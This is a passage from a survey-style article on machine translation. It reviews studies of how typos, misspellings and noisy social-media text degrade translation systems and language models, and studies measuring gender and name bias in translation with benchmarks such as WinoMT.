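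They compared four translation systems. The OPUS models are ordinary transformers with 74 to 235 million parameters, each built for a single language pair. The 3.3-billion-parameter version of NLLB handles 202 languages. Tower is a 7-billion-parameter language model that its developers adapted from Llama 2 to translate among ten languages. The fourth system is OpenAI's GPT-3.5, whose size is not public. The developers of the three open systems used no technique designed to make the systems robust to noise.

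Peters and Martins took sentences from FLORES, a standard test set, and misspelled between 10% and 100% of the words. They swapped neighbouring letters, dropped or doubled a letter, or replaced a letter with one next to it on the keyboard. They used the usual keyboard layout for each language. In Korean, they altered single keystrokes because each Korean character combines several letters.

### How fast quality falls

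They scored the translations with COMET and gave it the clean source sentence, so a system got credit for translating what the writer had meant. To summarise the results for all the noise levels in one number, they introduced COMET-slope. If $C(p)$ is the score when a share $p$ of the words contains an error, the slope is the number $\beta$ that best fits

$$C(p) - C(0) \approx \beta\, p$$

A slope of −20 means that the score falls by 2 points for every 10% of words misspelled, or by 20 points if every word is misspelled. (ROBUST, by contrast, describes a single noise level.) These are the results for English to German:

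| System | COMET, clean | Swapped letters | Missing letter | Doubled letter | Neighbouring key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 84.6 | −73.6 | −69.4 | −56.4 | −74.1 |
| NLLB | 87.8 | −22.5 | −22.1 | −3.7 | −26.2 |
| Tower | 88.2 | −19.4 | −18.4 | −3.2 | −28.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 88.5 | −3.9 | −6.6 | −1.1 | −8.2 |

On clean text, the four systems are within four points of each other. With swapped letters, OPUS's slope is 19 times as steep as GPT-3.5's. Since the systems start out so close, general translation quality can't explain the difference.

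The slope equals the loss at 100% only if quality falls at a constant rate. If quality falls quickly at first and then levels off, because a very bad translation can't get much worse, the slope overstates the loss at 100% and understates it at low error rates. The figure for OPUS, which would leave it with a score of 11, is therefore best read as a sign of very steep decline.

Noisy English Reddit comments have an error rate of about 2.2%. At that rate, the slopes for swapped letters imply a loss of 1.6 COMET points for OPUS, 0.5 for NLLB, 0.4 for Tower and less than 0.1 for GPT-3.5. Nishimwe and colleagues treat a difference of more than 0.5 points as meaningful, so only the OPUS loss is clearly meaningful at this rate.

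GPT-3.5 was much less robust on Korean. Its slope for swapped letters was −20.9 from Korean to English, close to NLLB's −22.9, while its other slopes for swaps were all between −3.8 and −6.8. Its mistakes may also be hard to notice for a reader who doesn't know the source language. As Peters and Martins added more swaps to French sentences, the translations by NLLB and GPT-3.5 got worse, but the English stayed fluent.

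### Size, languages and tokenizers

OPUS is by far the smallest of the four systems and the only one that handles a single language pair, so either difference might explain its brittleness. To check, Peters and Martins added three more systems to the test on English sentences with swapped letters. The 1.2-billion-parameter version of M2M-100 lost nearly as much quality as OPUS, while the 1.3-billion-parameter version of NLLB did about as well as the 3.3-billion version. M2M-100 and the smaller NLLB are about the same size and both handle many languages, so neither size nor the number of languages is enough to make a system robust.

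Size may still help. The smallest NLLB model, with 600 million parameters, did worse than the larger ones, but it is also a compressed copy of a much larger model, so size may not explain the difference. Peters and Martins don't identify the cause, and comparing M2M with NLLB doesn't separate the effects of several differences in how their developers trained them.

They also measured how tokenizers split misspelled words. With a keyboard error in every word, the average number of pieces per English word rose from 1.25 to 2.71 with an OPUS tokenizer, from 1.40 to 2.20 with NLLB's and from 1.24 to 2.23 with GPT-3.5's. OPUS's tokenizer breaks up misspelled words the most, which fits its poor results. But GPT-3.5's tokenizer also produces 80% more pieces than on clean text, and the model loses very little quality, so it must be good at recovering words from unfamiliar pieces.

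The Korean results are further evidence that the way a model splits words doesn't fully explain how well it translates text with typos. Tower and GPT-3.5 cut even correct Korean into many small pieces (6.4 and 4.2 per word), so a typo changes a smaller share of them. After a swap in every word, the overlap (F1) between the clean and misspelled sequences of pieces was 50% for Tower and 28% for NLLB. Yet Tower lost slightly more quality than NLLB from Korean to English. Tower may not handle Korean well enough to benefit much from the intact pieces.

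In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to follow errors through the layers of four versions of GPT-2, a model from 2019, and two small versions of Qwen2.5. In GPT-2, they compared each layer's vectors for clean and perturbed text. Typos and random character changes reduced their similarity more than replacing or shuffling whole pieces did.

Reading this as a ranking of harm has two problems. First, as Chan and colleagues point out, a typo often turns one piece into two, which shifts everything after it by one place, so the comparison is between vectors for different words. Second, the amount of text affected differs, because a 5% chance of an error per character affects about 23% of five-letter words, while a 5% chance per piece affects only 5% of the pieces.

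They tested more directly what happens inside the network. They took the output of one attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text, from the run on clean text and inserted it into the run on perturbed text. Then they measured how much of the damage this repaired. Heads that promote copying of the pieces they attend to tended to repair more. But the method requires both texts to have the same number of pieces, so they could use it only for replaced and shuffled pieces, and it provides little evidence about typos.

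The study helps with the question of how much the search for damaging edits adds, which Michel and colleagues left open in their attacks on translation. Replacements chosen with a gradient changed the behaviour of all six models more than random replacements in the same positions. However, the models were continuing English text, not translating it.

### What happens on social media

Since ordinary text has far fewer errors than these tests, Peters and Martins also used the Reddit comments in MTNT. From English to French, OPUS scored 77.5 on COMET, NLLB 79.2, Tower 80.7 and GPT-3.5 81.3. The gap between OPUS and GPT-3.5 was 3.8 points, compared with 1.1 on the clean FLORES sentences.

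Typos explain only part of the widening gap. Based on the slopes, misspellings in 2.2% of words should widen it by 1.0 to 1.5 points, depending on the type of error, but it widened by 2.7. The rest presumably comes from slang, jargon and the like. Further training on MTNT's training data raised OPUS to 79.4, slightly above NLLB without such training.

To isolate the effect of non-standard spelling, Peters and Martins turned to MultiLexNorm, a collection that consists mainly of tweets paired with hand-corrected versions. Between 6.9% and 8.9% of the words in the English, German and Spanish texts were non-standard. The collection has no reference translations, so they used a quality estimator and calculated

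$$\Delta\text{QE} = \text{QE}(x_c, y_c) - \text{QE}(x_c, y_n)$$

where $x_c$ is the corrected tweet, $y_c$ is its translation and $y_n$ is the translation of the original, uncorrected tweet. QE is the estimated quality. Both translations are compared with the corrected tweet, so the difference estimates what the non-standard spelling cost.

From English to German, OPUS lost 6.5 points on natural noise, NLLB 2.7, Tower 1.7 and GPT-3.5 1.2. The order is the same as on synthetic noise, but the differences are much smaller. OPUS lost about 6 times as much as GPT-3.5, compared with 19 times as much with swapped letters. From Spanish to English, it lost only 3 times as much. This is good evidence that the larger models handle natural noise better, but also that tests with swapped letters exaggerate their advantage.

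Tower lost less quality than NLLB in all four language directions, but NLLB's translations of the original and corrected tweets shared more word sequences in three of them. Comparing wording would therefore have ranked the models differently. Tower seems to change its wording more often without making the translation worse.

Peters and Martins knew of no collection with noisy sentences, corrected versions and reference translations. RoCS-MT, one of the four collections that Nishimwe and colleagues compared, has all three. Its creators corrected Reddit sentences by hand and then had them translated. On another, a collection of French social media text, NLLB scored up to about 10 COMET points higher than three language models, but language models did better on the other collections.

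### Correcting the spelling first

A simple remedy is to correct the source text before translating it. Google's spelling checker recovered only part of the loss in Belinkov and Bisk's experiment, but newer correctors use more context. Peters and Martins tried two on English text. One was JamSpell, a fast program that chooses corrections using three-word sequences. The other, a neural network with 1.2 billion parameters based on the mT5 model, rewrites the whole sentence.

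When every word contained a swap, the misspelled text had a chrF score of 40 against the clean text. JamSpell raised this to 76 and mT5 to 86. Correction with mT5 improved OPUS's French translations by more than 40 COMET points when at least half of the words contained an error. NLLB and Tower gained less, and GPT-3.5 did slightly worse with correction.

A spelling corrector can at most recover the translation quality lost to typos, and it also makes mistakes of its own. OPUS loses so much quality with each typo that even an imperfect corrector helps on badly misspelled text. GPT-3.5 can usually work out the intended word from the whole sentence, so it gains little from a corrector, and its translations get worse when the corrector picks the wrong word.

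On the Reddit comments, correction lowered the scores of all four systems by 1.1 to 1.7 COMET points. The comments had few typos to fix, and the correctors were trained on other kinds of text, so they probably changed some slang and names that were already correct. With mT5 and Tower, correction improved 29% of the translations and damaged 35%. JamSpell affected fewer translations, improving 9% and damaging 24%.

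Choosing the best of the three translations for each sentence (uncorrected, JamSpell and mT5) would have added about 1 point. Peters and Martins take this as a sign that better correction could help with social media. This evidence is weak because the choice requires a reference translation, and picking the best of three attempts usually raises a score even if they differ only by chance.

### Realistic typos in twelve languages

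The results are less encouraging in other languages. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 open models on translation, reading comprehension, mathematics and other tasks. The models were from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and OLMo 2 families, with 1 to 13 billion parameters. Half were base models, and the other half were versions of them trained to follow instructions.

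Their program, MulTypo, imitates the errors people make when typing. It picks long words more often than short ones and never changes the first letter. It replaces a letter only with its left or right neighbour on the keyboard, and it swaps two letters only if a typist would type them with different hands. It leaves numbers unchanged, since changing them could change the answer to a mathematics problem.

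To check whether the errors look real, Zhao and colleagues asked at least 15 people per language to judge 30 sentences. On average, English speakers found 10.0 of the 15 MulTypo sentences natural, compared with 4.8 of the 15 whose errors were not based on the keyboard. MulTypo also did significantly better in ten of the other eleven languages, but not in Arabic.

They changed 10%, 40% or 70% of the words, and scores fell steadily on almost every task. For translation between English and three other languages, the instruction-trained Gemma model with 4 billion parameters scored as follows:

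| Source of the errors | 10% | 40% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MulTypo | 35.4 | 31.4 | 29.7 |
| Same four types of error, ignoring the keyboard | 35.5 | 30.2 | 24.2 |
| Wikipedia edit history | 35.2 | 28.1 | 22.5 |

Zhao and colleagues suggest that models cope better with realistic errors because they saw similar ones in training. That would explain why MulTypo did less damage than errors that ignored the keyboard. But in translation, the Wikipedia errors did the most damage, even though people had made them. This may be because the Wikipedia list also includes some errors that replace one word with another that has a different meaning.

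Even so, this is a large improvement on older systems. Raising the rate of Wikipedia errors from 10% to 40% lowered Gemma's score by 20%. Over nearly the same range, Karpukhin and colleagues' 2019 system lost 55% of its BLEU score on German with similar lists of mistakes. The comparison is rough because the languages and test sentences differ.

Larger models usually lost a smaller share of their score. Averaged over all the tasks, a typo rate of 10% lowered the scores of the instruction-trained Gemma models by 9.9%, 5.7% and 3.7%, from smallest to largest. But the smallest and largest Qwen models both lost 5.7%. Training models to follow instructions raised their scores on clean text but did not make them more robust.

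#### Translating from English and into English

Typos harmed translation from English less than translation into English in all three families, and the difference was clearest for languages with little training data, such as Armenian and Georgian. This is likely because the typos are in the source text, and the models were trained on far more English, including misspelled English, than Armenian.

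The systems that Peters and Martins tested fit this explanation fairly well. Tower, which comes from a general language model, had slopes of −17 to −19 for swapped letters when translating from English and −26 to −29 when translating into English. NLLB showed no consistent difference. OPUS did better when translating into English, but OPUS models are trained on pairs of translated sentences, so their training data contains about as much of the other language as of English.

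#### Are the two studies compatible?

Peters and Martins conclude that robustness has increased, while Zhao and colleagues stress that typos still lower performance. Both can be true, because the first claim compares newer systems with older ones and the second compares the same model on clean and misspelled text. Tower's slope also implies a steady loss, reaching about 2 COMET points at a 10% error rate.

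Other differences make Zhao and colleagues' results look worse. They tested no counterpart to GPT-3.5, the most robust system in the earlier study, and they included languages with little training data. Their lowest typo rate was already more than four times the error rate of noisy English Reddit comments. They also put typos in the three worked examples shown to the models before each question, and averaged many of their results over mathematics and other tasks. Their translation scores are not on the COMET scale, so the losses in points can't be compared with those in the earlier study.

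Losses are modest when the text contains fewer errors. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) left out French accents or apostrophes, or added keyboard typos, in at most about 10% of the words and tested six Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models on the results. At the higher of two error levels, accuracy fell by 0.6 to 1.8 percentage points, with keyboard typos causing the largest drop. The tasks were multiple-choice questions and classification, so this is only indirect evidence about translation.

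### Typos in the instructions

People who ask a language model for a translation can also misspell the request. In *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?*, Schmidtová, Bafna and colleagues (2025) put errors in the prompt, as in "Tranzlate dhiss from", but left the source text and the language names unchanged. They tested six models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on German to English, English to Chinese and Czech to Ukrainian.

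Misspellings did more harm than clumsy or very informal phrasing. The correlation between translation quality and a prompt's similarity to the correct version was 0.75 for words spelled as they sound, 0.49 for common spelling mistakes and 0.18 for the simplified phrases a learner might use. These correlations measure how consistently quality falls as the prompt gets worse, not how much it falls. In most cases, the choice between four correctly written prompts affected quality more than realistic errors in any of them did.

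The translations themselves often changed little. Scores fell mainly because the models added explanations, repeated the source or answered in the wrong language, much like the language models in Guerreiro and colleagues' study of hallucinations. GPT-4o-mini's lower scores, however, more often reflected worse translations. Some models still translated correctly when only the source text and the language names in the prompt were readable.

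It is therefore hard to say how much these errors would bother a user. An added explanation lowers the score even though a person could easily find the translation in the reply. But COMET doesn't penalise translations into the wrong language, so a Russian translation may score well when the user asked for Ukrainian.

### The newest models

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) used exam questions and similar tasks to test whether the largest commercial models still have such problems. Their word-level changes included typos, extra spaces, split or merged words and the deletion of common words such as "the". For each model, they averaged the losses from the most damaging change on each of six multiple-choice tests.

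Claude Opus 4.5 lost 6.5 percentage points, while six open models lost between 7.1 and 9.4. GPT-5 lost 9.3, but it ran with minimal reasoning and might do better in normal use. These figures are for the worst of several changes. Typos alone lowered Claude's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, by only about 2%. Letting Claude reason step by step reduced its average loss under three word-level changes only slightly, from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

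Romanou and colleagues also measured how often a model's answer to the same question changes between versions. With $Y$ equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $D$ for the question and $P$ for the version, the total variation is

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \operatorname{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}_P[Y \mid D]\big) + \mathbb{E}_D\big[\operatorname{Var}_P(Y \mid D)\big]$$

The first term is large if the model consistently gets some questions right and others wrong. The second term is large if rewording or misspelling a question often changes whether the model answers it correctly. A question that the model gets right in half its versions adds the most to the second term, and one that it always gets right adds nothing.

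The second term made up roughly half of the variation for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the two commercial ones. The term can be this large even when average accuracy falls only a few points, because answers that change from wrong to right offset those that change from right to wrong. The shares are upper limits, since each version ran only once and some answers might have changed anyway.

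These results make it risky to assume that a model is robust because it is large, but they don't show that Claude or GPT-5 translates misspelled text badly. A multiple-choice answer is either right or wrong and may depend on a single word, while a translation with one bad word can still get a high score.

No published study appears to measure how typing errors in the source affect translation by the leading models released in 2026. Kalikman and colleagues tested recent translators on edited texts, but they replaced whole words. *CULTURE-MT* (2026) assesses whether 15 models' translations of social media text work culturally. The best model, Gemini 3, got the top rating for 38% of its translations, but the test doesn't measure the effect of spelling separately.

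The closest evidence on a leading company's 2026 model comes from Korean exam questions. According to *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026), errors in the letters that make up Korean characters still lower the accuracy of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, more than missing spaces do. Flash-Lite is a lightweight model, so larger ones from the same year may do better.

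*Lius* (2026) describes a new translation model for Kupang Malay, a smaller language of eastern Indonesia, and includes a few tests with damaged input. The model correctly translated "emudian", presumably a misspelling of Indonesian *kemudian* ("then"), as *abis itu* ("after that"). When whole words were missing from the source, it sometimes inserted unrelated ones.

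## Changing names, pronouns and adjectives to expose bias in translation

English speakers can mention a doctor without revealing the doctor's gender. This is harder in Spanish, where a male doctor is *el doctor* and a female doctor is *la doctora*. Jourdan, Chevalier and Favre explain in *FairTranslate* (2025) that in French the noun's gender also affects articles, adjectives and some verb forms. A system translating from English into such a language has to pick a gender even if the English gives none, and its choices show which jobs it associates with men and which with women.

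If the English sentence calls the doctor "she", the masculine *el doctor* is a wrong translation. When the sentence doesn't indicate the doctor's gender, either *el doctor* or *la doctora* can be right, and bias shows only as a pattern over many sentences. A name like Gloria falls between these cases because it suggests a gender without stating it.

Researchers test for gender bias in translation by changing one gendered word and checking whether the others change. Fadaee and Monz changed "he" to "she" in this way, though mainly to look for unstable translations.

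### Sentences in which a pronoun settles the gender

The best-known test is WinoMT, which Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer (2019) introduced in *Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation*. It consists of 3,888 English sentences from two older collections, Winogender and WinoBias. Each sentence mentions a person by occupation or role, usually alongside a second person, and has a pronoun that refers to one of them. In "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation", for example, "her" refers to the doctor, so a correct Spanish translation starts with *La doctora*. A biased system may instead write *El doctor* and make the nurse female.

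The pronoun is masculine in 1,826 sentences, feminine in 1,822 and neutral in the other 240. The collection also has equal numbers of stereotypical roles (a female nurse) and counter-stereotypical ones (a male receptionist), based on US labour statistics.

A program translates each sentence, finds the word that corresponds to the occupation and reads its gender from its article or ending. This requires no reference translations, but it also means that WinoMT can't measure other aspects of translation quality, as Saunders and Byrne point out in *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem* (2020).

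Stanovsky and colleagues used three measures. Accuracy is the share of sentences in which the occupation has the right gender. The other two are gaps:

$$\Delta_G = F_1^{\text{masc}} - F_1^{\text{fem}}, \qquad \Delta_S = \text{Acc}_{\text{stereotypical}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{counter-stereotypical}}$$

$F_1^{\text{masc}}$ is the harmonic mean of two shares: how many of the men got a masculine form, and how many of the masculine forms belonged to men. $F_1^{\text{fem}}$ is the same for women. (The paper describes $\Delta_S$ as a difference in $F_1$ too, but Kappl (2025), in *Are All Spanish Doctors Male?*, notes that the published code uses accuracy.)

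They tested Google Translate, Microsoft Translator, Amazon Translate and SYSTRAN on up to eight languages, plus two research systems on one language each. These are the results for Google, with the best accuracy of any commercial system for comparison:

| Target language | Google: accuracy | Google: ΔG | Google: ΔS | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 53.1 | 23.4 | 21.3 | 59.4 (Amazon) |
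| French | 63.6 | 6.4 | 26.7 | 63.6 (Google) |
| Italian | 39.6 | 32.9 | 21.5 | 42.4 (Amazon) |
| Russian | 37.7 | 36.8 | 11.4 | 39.7 (Amazon) |
| Ukrainian | 38.4 | 43.6 | 10.8 | 41.3 (Microsoft) |
| Hebrew | 53.7 | 7.9 | 37.8 | 53.7 (Google) |
| Arabic | 48.5 | 43.7 | 16.1 | 49.8 (Amazon) |
| German | 59.4 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 74.1 (Microsoft) |

Every system did better on stereotypical roles in every language. Every system also did better on men, except Microsoft's in German, where $\Delta_G$ was 0.

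The two gaps need to be read together, because a biased system can score near zero on one of them. A system that made everyone male would have a $\Delta_S$ of zero, because it would be right about half the time in both sets of roles. A system that always followed the stereotype would have a $\Delta_G$ close to zero. Microsoft's German system leaned towards following stereotypes, with a $\Delta_S$ of 30.2. SYSTRAN's Arabic system leaned towards making everyone male, with the lowest $\Delta_S$ of any commercial system (5.3) and the highest $\Delta_G$ (49.4).

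Translations with a masculine or feminine noun count as wrong for the 240 neutral sentences, so a system that made everyone male would have an accuracy of 47%. Google's Italian and Russian scores are well below that, which suggests that the program used to label the gender of the translated words often failed to recognise it. When native speakers checked samples from all the systems and languages, they agreed with the program on 87% of the labels and with each other on 90%.

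Some words are hard to label by gender. Italian and French shorten the article to *l'* before a vowel, which hides the gender, and Spanish *sastre* ("tailor") has no feminine form. In Russian, the masculine form of an occupation is often used for women too. *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias* (2025) reports that a parser labelled such forms "neutral". If the 2019 program did the same, its accuracies for Russian are too low. The stereotype gap is probably more reliable, because most of the occupations appear with both "he" and "she", so a word that is hard to label lowers both of the scores being compared.

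A system might also get the gender wrong because it can't identify whom the pronoun refers to, but this can't explain every error. *Gender Bias Amplification During Speed-Quality Optimization in Neural Machine Translation* (2021) found that systems also made such mistakes in simple sentences that clearly marked the person's gender.

### The "pretty" doctor

Stanovsky and colleagues then added "handsome" before each man's occupation and "pretty" before each woman's. Google Translate's accuracy rose from 53.1% to 63.5% in Spanish, from 37.7% to 48.9% in Russian and from 38.4% to 42.9% in Ukrainian.

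One of the sentences was "The janitor does not like the baker because she always messes up the kitchen". Google made the baker a man (*el panadero*) but translated "she" correctly as *ella*, so the information about gender had reached the translation without affecting the noun. With "the pretty baker", the output was *la panadera bonita*. This seems to show that the system responds more to a stereotype next to the noun than to a pronoun further away. (It isn't a practical remedy, since someone has to know who is female before adding the adjective.)

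But the experiment had no control, so the change could have come from either the association of "pretty" with women or the extra word before the noun. Troles and Schmid (2021) separated these two effects in *Extending Challenge Sets to Uncover Gender Bias in Machine Translation*. They added ten adjectives associated with women (such as "perky" and "brunette") and ten associated with men (such as "grizzled" and "debonair") to the WinoBias sentences, regardless of the pronoun, and translated them into German.

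This is how often women got a feminine form, calculated from their counts without the neutral and unusable translations:

| System | No adjective | "Masculine" adjective | "Feminine" adjective |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepL | 78.2% | 84.0% | 89.6% |
| Microsoft | 64.6% | 72.5% | 76.9% |
| Google | 55.5% | 65.8% | 68.9% |

Adjectives associated with men, such as "grizzled", also made the systems more likely to translate a woman as a woman. Their effect was about half that of adjectives associated with women for DeepL, and about three quarters for Google. Troles and Schmid conclude that Stanovsky and colleagues could very likely have used either of their adjectives in every sentence and still raised the accuracy. DeepL's figures are the most trustworthy, because 14% of Google's translations and 19% of Microsoft's were unusable with adjectives associated with men.

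The association therefore matters, but less than the 2019 result suggests. It isn't clear why an unrelated adjective helps. Perhaps "the developer" is so common in the training data that the systems have an almost fixed translation for it, and an unusual adjective breaks up the phrase.

Troles and Schmid also wrote sentences with no pronoun, such as "The X dances in the club", where X is an occupation. The three systems used feminine nouns in only 6% to 12% of translations when the verb was stereotypically feminine and 5% to 7% when it was stereotypically masculine. The occupation mattered more than the verb. Feminine forms made up 18% to 25% of the translations for the third of occupations most associated with women, and less than 2% for the rest. Farkas and Németh (2020), in *How to Measure Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, similarly found that when Google translated Hungarian's gender-neutral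 pronouns into English, occupations affected its choice of pronoun more than adjectives did.

### Gloria the developer

Names are a weaker clue to gender than pronouns. One English-to-German system correctly used the feminine *die Entwicklerin* when translating "She is the developer of the company", but switched to the masculine *der Entwickler* when "Gloria" replaced "She". *Measuring and Mitigating Name Biases in Neural Machine Translation* (Wang, Rubinstein and Cohn, 2022) gives this example and tests how often such errors occur.

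They wrote 30 template sentences about named people, each with a noun that has to match the person's gender in German and French. They first tried each template with "he" and "she" and dropped it if the system gave the same form of the noun both times. Some German systems, for example, always used the feminine form of "teacher". They then filled the remaining templates with 200 first names from US birth records and 200 full names from web pages. Half the names in each set were women's, and every first name was more than three times as common for one gender as for the other.

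These are the shares of German nouns with the right gender:

| System | Men, full name | Women, full name | Women, first name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial A | 99% | 86% | 84% |
| Commercial B | 99% | 86% | 84% |
| Commercial C | 99% | 70% | 58% |
| Transformer, WMT 2019 | 99% | 81% | 67% |
| Transformer, WMT 2016 | 97% | 74% | 52% |
| Convolutional network, WMT 2017 | 97% | 11% | 6% |
| Own system, 5.9 million sentence pairs | 96% | 51% | 26% |
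| Own system, 210,000 sentence pairs | 99% | 1% | 0% |

The commercial systems are Google, Bing and Amazon, in an order that Wang and colleagues don't disclose. They were a little more even in French, with 96% to 100% for men and 80% to 89% for women.

Nearly all the names that get the wrong gender are women's, and the systems do worse on first names than on full names. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because their list of first names contains more rare ones, and because a full name gives the system more information. The smallest system also scores 99% for men, but by using the masculine form for practically everyone, so the high scores for men don't show that the systems recognise men's names.

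A higher BLEU score doesn't guarantee that a system handles names better. Wang and colleagues' larger system scored higher than the 2016 transformer (38.1 against 37.0) but got the gender right for far fewer women.

A name also only suggests a person's gender, and the US birth records don't show how names are used in other countries. Andrea, for example, is usually a woman's name in the United States and a man's name in Italy. A name like Gloria is rarely ambiguous, so a human translator would write *Entwicklerin* without hesitation.

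### When a name changes the tone

Changing a name can also change the translation of words that have nothing to do with gender. Some English words can be praise or criticism, and Chinese often has separate words for the two. One commercial system translated "sensational" as a Chinese word meaning "appalling" when Alice gave the speech, and as one meaning "startling" when James did. Similarly, "concocted" a plan became "fabricated" for Alice and "formulated" for James.

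Wang and colleagues put celebrities' names into 30 sentences, each containing an ambiguous word that could be translated positively or negatively. They used ten men and ten women from each of seven occupations. For each name, they calculated the share of sentences in which the word was translated positively. The gap between the names with the highest and lowest shares was 0.17 to 0.30 in the commercial systems and 0.40 in their own system.

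These gaps show that names affect the choice of words, but they are weak evidence that a system favours particular people. A gap of 0.20 is six sentences out of 30. Even if names affected only six sentences, each as randomly as a coin toss, the best and worst of 140 names would usually be about that far apart. Alice and James aren't typical either, because men and women had similar averages. In the one system for which Wang and colleagues show the details, actors did better than actresses, while female politicians and entrepreneurs did better than male ones.

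They also filled the slots with words for race and nationality. "Black man" and "Japanese man" got the most negative translations, and "Asian" and "Australian" the most positive. This is more worrying than a gap between two celebrities because each of these terms applies to millions of people. However, the result comes from the same 30 sentences and a single system.

### Switching names during training

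A system may see a rare woman's name only once or twice in training, so it has little chance to learn which forms go with it. And if a name appears only in crime reports, the system may learn to associate it with negative words. Wang and colleagues' remedy, SwitchEntity, gives each name more varied company:

1. Find the names of people, places and organisations in both halves of each training pair, and match them up.
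2. Sort the people's names by gender, using the first name.
3. Each time the system goes through the training data, replace every name with a random one of the same kind.

In "Candidate Al Gore concedes the US election", "JAY-Z" can then replace "Al Gore" in both the English and the German. A woman's name can't, because *Kandidat* would also have to change to its feminine form.

For the larger German system, accuracy on women's full names rose from 51% to 79%. For two systems with small training sets, it rose from 1% to 15% in German and from 2% to 16% in French. Accuracy on men's names fell by about three points each time, and BLEU changed by no more than 0.3. The sentiment gap in the Chinese system fell from 0.40 to 0.21.

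Wang and colleagues write that the method "effectively eliminates the problem", which is too strong, since even the best of these systems was wrong about one woman in five. The method moves women's names around but adds no sentences about women, so it can't do much if the training data contains few feminine forms.

### Language models and stated gender

Language models are better at keeping a gender that is stated in the source. Kappl translated 288 WinoMT-style sentences from German, which marks the gender of both people with articles and endings (*die Managerin*, *der Reiniger*). GPT-4o-mini was the most accurate of six systems in all seven target languages, with scores from 55.4% in Russian to 95.8% in Spanish. Google Translate scored between 42.7% and 66.8%. The average $\Delta_G$ was between 2 and 3 points for GPT-4o-mini and about 15 for Google Translate.

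The true scores are probably higher, because the program that identifies gender failed more often than in earlier studies. But the test can also miss bias. Kappl found that a female teacher was translated into Spanish as *maestra* and a male teacher as *profesor*. The test counts both as correct because they have the right gender, although *profesor* sounds more academic.

An accuracy score has another weakness, which is that a system can earn points by following stereotypes. Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation*, therefore use pairs of WinoMT sentences that differ only in the pronoun, and count a pair only if both translations are right:

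$$\text{MPA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{I}\big[\,g_i(\text{he}) = \text{masculine and } g_i(\text{she}) = \text{feminine}\,\big]$$

Here MPA stands for minimal pair accuracy, and $g_i(\text{he})$ is the gender of the translated occupation in pair $i$ when the pronoun is "he". A system that ignores the pronoun scores zero, and one that tosses a coin for each sentence scores 25% on average. The second measure, prior bias, shows how the system translates occupations when the pronoun doesn't indicate gender. It is the share of occupations that become masculine when the pronoun is replaced with "they", leaving out those whose gender the program can't detect.

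In a later paper, Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026), in *From Gender Priors to Contextual Disambiguation in MT*, applied both measures to two general language models and three translation models built on them, with 7 or 9 billion parameters. These are the results from English, in percent:

| Model | MPA, Italian | MPA, Spanish | Masculine with "they", Italian | Masculine with "they", Spanish |
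|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 12.9 | 16.4 | 85.8 | 85.6 |
| TowerInstruct (from Llama 2) | 33.3 | 43.6 | 76.3 | 77.7 |
| Gemma 2 | 10.2 | 20.4 | 85.7 | 87.4 |
| GemmaX2 (from Gemma 2) | 43.2 | 72.2 | 78.1 | 73.4 |
| TowerPlus (from Gemma 2) | 64.3 | 87.0 | 89.1 | 92.8 |

Training for translation made models much better at using the pronoun to determine gender. TowerPlus does this best, but it also chooses the masculine most often when the source doesn't state a gender. Ignoring a stated gender and guessing an unstated one are therefore separate problems, and a developer can make much progress on the first without reducing the second.

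Italian scores may be too low, because a pair counts as wrong if the program fails to detect the gender in either translation. In the earlier paper, it found no gender in 9% to 13% of the Italian translations. That paper also shows that a language model doesn't necessarily score higher than an older translation system. TowerInstruct's MPA in Italian was 36.7%, slightly below mBART's 38.5%.

To see how the models use the pronoun, Manna and colleagues took sentences that each model had translated correctly and switched off the attention heads that responded most to the pronoun, less than 3% of the total. TowerInstruct's preferred article then changed from feminine to masculine in 74% to 79% of the sentences about women, and TowerPlus's in 19% to 28%. No model's preferred article changed in more than 10% of the sentences about men. Switching off random heads had almost no effect. This is good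 evidence that masculine is the default in these models and that feminine forms depend on a signal from the pronoun.

The problem also persists in the most popular products. In July 2026, ChatGPT translated "housekeeper" into Italian as the feminine *la governante* even when the pronoun was "he". This single example is slightly unfair, because *il governante* normally means a ruler and Italian uses a different word for a male housekeeper.

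### When the source leaves gender open

Basque has no grammatical gender, even in its pronouns, so a Basque sentence often contains no clue to which gender a Spanish translation should use. Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez (2026), in *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language*, adapted WinoMT into 1,827 Basque sentences and had 15 systems translate them into Spanish, and most of them into French as well. All 15 systems, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Google Translate, favoured masculine forms. *ConGA* (2026) reports the same default in two models translating ambiguous sentences from English.

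Murillo and colleagues compared the results with employment figures for the Basque Country, using a score called GRAPE:

$$\text{GRAPE-M} = \frac{\text{share of masculine translations}}{\text{real share of men}} - 1$$

A score of zero means that the two shares match. Housekeepers had the highest score, 23.4 in Spanish. Since 96.5% of housekeepers there are women, this implies that roughly 85% of the translations used the masculine form. The score exaggerates differences between occupations, because it can't exceed 1 for a job that men and women hold equally. Nurse was the only occupation that several systems usually made feminine.

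The genders in the translations partly reflected who does which job. Across occupations, the correlation between the translations and the employment figures was 0.49 for GPT-5 in Spanish, 0.39 for Google and 0.19 for Claude. But correlation doesn't measure the overall skew toward one gender, so a system can have a high correlation and still translate most people as male.

Matching the statistics is also a doubtful goal. Jourdan and colleagues argue that figures about who does a job now can turn into norms about who ought to do it. A translator also can't tell from those figures whether the housekeeper in a particular sentence is a woman.

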